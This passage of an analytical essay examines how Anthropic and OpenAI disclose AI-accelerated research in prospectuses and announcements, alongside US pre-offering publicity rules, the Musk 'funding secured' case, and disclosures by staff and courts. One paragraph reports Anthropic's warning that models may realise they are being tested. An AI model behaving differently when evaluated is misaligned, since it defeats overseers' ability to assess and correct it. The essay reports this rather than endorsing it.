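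| 26 October | Prospectus | AI-assisted research may make models advance faster than safeguards | A risk, with no date |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | Future models may soon bring "dramatically accelerated progress", but no current model has crossed the threshold | A forecast about unreleased models |

A company can produce eight times as much code while its research speeds up less than twofold, because coding is only part of research. Suppose coding used to take 40% of the time in a research project, and AI makes it eight times faster. Coding now takes 5% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the project takes 65% as long, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. The same improvement would double the speed of research only if coding had taken about 57% of the time. Some of the extra code may also be of little use.

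In a passage of the June essay that Scientific American quotes, Anthropic wrote of AI that could build its successors, "We are not there yet," though it added that this might come sooner than most institutions were ready for. Some readers saw the essay as marketing, but *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the company still understated the risks.

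Amodei's September essay and the system card are harder to reconcile, because he said AI's help with research was the main cause of the recent acceleration. "Drastically faster" could still describe something short of a doubling. If AI made research 60% faster, a year's progress would take seven and a half months, which might feel drastic to the people doing it. A doubling that had lasted only a few weeks also wouldn't count as sustained. The two statements are compatible, but a reader of the essay would probably have guessed a larger speedup than a reader of the card.

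*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes a warning in Anthropic's October prospectus that AI-assisted research might advance its models faster than the company could develop matching safety measures. In the amended version in November, Anthropic admitted that it had previously been slow to notice a large increase in its research speed and might be again, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026).

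If Anthropic can miss a speed-up while it is happening, the September finding may mean only that the company hadn't detected a sustained doubling yet. Anthropic is also cautious about what its safety tests can detect. Wang and Soni quote its warning that models may realize they are being tested, which creates "a significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess them.

The amendment also gave competitors a clue about unreleased models. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reports that Anthropic expected, based on internal estimates, that future models might imminently meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. The company was still assessing the data. A competitor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's next models were considerably better at research than those on sale, though Hunt notes that Anthropic didn't give the evidence.

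The admission about missing an earlier speed-up is better evidence of candour than the forecast, which 凤凰网 acknowledges sceptics may dismiss as advertising. The admission makes Anthropic look less in control of its own research and would be a strange thing to invent for investors.

### Did the prospectus play down the danger?

After reading the October version, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice" and treated controlling AI as a mostly routine problem. He also thought the company was playing down how much it would sacrifice for safety.

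Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, had nearly the opposite reaction and called the warnings perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people at the company shared this concern. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

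Nolan compares the prospectus with those of ordinary companies, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Mowshowitz is right that the prospectus is milder than those statements. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who reads in the prospectus that AI "could pose" such a risk can't tell whether the company means one chance in four or one in a thousand.

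Anthropic published the amendment five days after his review. It is the closest thing to a reply, though nothing suggests that Anthropic wrote it in answer to him. The amendment made the warning about AI-led research much more specific. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, had already told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety".

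Anthropic's clearest inconsistency is that Amodei proposed that the industry slow down together, while the company kept releasing models. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after his essay and launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, a day before it announced the price range for its shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The launches don't break a promise, because his proposal was for a joint slowdown, but anyone who took the essay as a sign that Anthropic would release models less often was wrong.

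The prospectus also contains a tension. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as getting AI to improve itself. But in the amendment, Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect that it could safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human supervision, even once this became technically possible. It was considering changes to its scaling policy to keep humans in control. The two positions are compatible only if supervised research is fast enough to beat a competitor who supervises less.

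### OpenAI meets its own deadline

Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the company might fail completely at this. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal.

A public deadline normally makes it harder to exaggerate, because everyone can see whether the company misses it. OpenAI's deadline was less demanding than it sounds, because the company both defined the intern and judged whether it had built one. It defined the intern as a system that can complete, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI was also looking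 for investors that month.

OpenAI's announcement sounds more advanced than Anthropic's card, but we can't tell from them which company was ahead because the two companies measured different things. OpenAI described which tasks its AI could do, while Anthropic reported how much faster research had become and found no sustained doubling. A lab could have a very capable AI intern and still wait weeks for a training run to finish.

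OpenAI has also made it harder for itself to go quiet later. If it stops mentioning the automated researcher in 2027, competitors will wonder whether the project is failing or has succeeded early.

### What a company may say before it sells shares

US law restricts publicity while a company prepares to sell shares to the public, so that investors rely on the prospectus rather than interviews. Lawyers call a breach of these rules gun-jumping.

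The company can't offer shares to ordinary investors until it publicly files its registration statement, and a confidential draft doesn't count. The SEC defines an offer broadly enough to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares without mentioning them. After the public filing, executives can promote the shares in person, but written offers generally have to be in a prospectus or another document that meets the SEC's rules. The company can complete sales only once the registration takes effect.

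Several exceptions let a company keep communicating before an offering. Rule 135 allows a short notice that it plans an offering, with basic facts such as the type of shares and the expected timing, but not the names of the banks. A company can also continue to publish the factual information it normally gives customers, including product announcements, though this exception doesn't cover forecasts if the company isn't yet public. A company can also meet large institutional investors to gauge their interest.

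In a Rule 135 notice on 1 June, Anthropic said that it had submitted a draft, which "gives us the option to go public after the SEC completes its review", and that it had not yet set the price or number of shares. It added that the notice was not an offer, and it did not mention Claude or revenue. Anthropic warned on the cover of its October prospectus that the information was "not complete and may be changed" and that nobody could buy shares until the registration took effect.

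Anthropic's essays were much livelier than these notices, but another exception protects statements that a company makes more than 30 days before its public filing if they don't mention the offering. The June essay appeared 144 days before the filing and Amodei's essay 44 days before, so both were early enough. The company must also take reasonable steps to stop such a statement from spreading during the last 30 days, which is difficult for an essay on a public website. Anthropic could also argue that an essay about AI policy was not an offer of shares.

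If a company breaks the rules, buyers may be able to demand their money back for up to a year, and the SEC can delay the offering. In August 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders days before the company went public. Google added the whole interview to its prospectus and warned that it might have to buy back shares if a court found a violation. In 2011, just after the online discount company Groupon filed to go public, its chairman told a reporter that it would be "wildly profitable", and Groupon had to tell investors to ignore his statement.

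These rules make some hype harder, particularly forecasts about models that don't exist yet. They also give a company a respectable excuse for silence. A competitor learns little when executives refuse to discuss unreleased models before an offering, because their lawyers would demand silence whether or not the company had a lead.

The caution usually continues after trading starts. For 25 days after an offering of exchange-listed shares, dealers must still give buyers a prospectus, and many companies avoid dramatic announcements during that period. This might explain the "constraint" that Alpöge mentioned alongside his claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

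### "Funding secured"

On 7 August 2018 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and that funding was "secured". Tesla's shares closed about 11% higher that day. According to the SEC, Musk had discussed the idea with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund but hadn't agreed on a price or any other essential terms. He had added a 20% premium to the share price, which came to $419, and rounded it up to $420, partly because he thought the number's association with cannabis would amuse his girlfriend.

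The SEC sued Musk for fraud. He and Tesla settled for $20 million each without admitting wrongdoing, and he gave up the chairmanship for at least three years. Tesla also agreed to supervise his posts about the company. It had told investors in 2013 that it would use his Twitter account to announce company news, so it would have had difficulty arguing that the message was private.

Shareholders who sued separately lost. The judge ruled before the trial that Musk's posts were untrue and that he had been reckless in making them, but a jury found him not liable in February 2023.

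Under the fraud rules, a false statement that reaches investors can be unlawful wherever an executive makes it, including on social media. Under Regulation FD, which stops listed companies from giving important news only to favoured investors, the separate question is whether a post has properly informed everyone. The SEC considered this after Reed Hastings, the chief executive of Netflix, wrote on Facebook in July 2012 that customers had watched more than a billion hours in a month. It took no action against him and said in 2013 that companies could use social media to announce such news if they had told investors which accounts to follow.

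If Amodei wrote on his personal website that an unreleased Claude was a year ahead of its competitors, Anthropic would want to have told investors beforehand to look there for company news. Regulation FD doesn't cover Altman's posts while OpenAI is private. But OpenAI sells shares to private investors, so a false claim or denial on X could still help prove fraud. Musk faces the same rules again with SpaceX, whose shareholders now own xAI and can follow his remarks about its models.

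### What executives can't control

Executives can clear their essays with lawyers, but departing employees may say what they think. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers preparing the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would turn this warning into a risk factor. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at more than 10%.

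Discussing Coxon's resignation, The State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic could talk about existential risk with little downside, because doing so helped distinguish it from competitors. In a prospectus, the subject becomes a formal disclosure that executives and directors sign. Anthropic would also have struggled to suggest that only outsiders worried about extinction after Coxon and Hubinger had spoken publicly.

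In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologized and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

The law also gives employees some protection. SEC rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the agency, and California's SB 53 protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Neither lets an engineer give a training method to a competitor. So former employees can most safely reveal how worried they are, and perhaps that a stronger model exists, but not how it works.

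Courts can force people to disclose evidence that nobody chose to publish. During Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written the board a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also described talks held just after the board removed Altman in November 2023 about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. A law firm that reviewed the removal had concluded in 2024 that Altman's conduct didn't require removing him.

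In January 2026 the court released private notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had written in 2017. He worried that if the founders said they were committed to the non-profit and then adopted a for-profit structure three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI answered that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes selectively. Even so, the notes let readers compare OpenAI's public promises with what Brockman privately thought at the time.

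The dispute also brought to light a private opinion about OpenAI's technical position. In December 2018, ten months after leaving the board, Musk emailed its leaders that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant beside Google and DeepMind without dramatic changes. Two months later, newspapers were describing GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. The public couldn't compare that coverage with Musk's assessment until OpenAI published the email in 2024.

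Messages disclosed in court come out far too late to help a competitor, since technical leads usually last months. But an executive who denies having a better model must consider that a jury may read his messages. He may respond by being more honest, or by putting less in writing. In 2023 a federal judge penalized Google for letting employees' chats delete themselves during a lawsuit by Epic Games, so a company that destroys records once it is in court may hurt its case.
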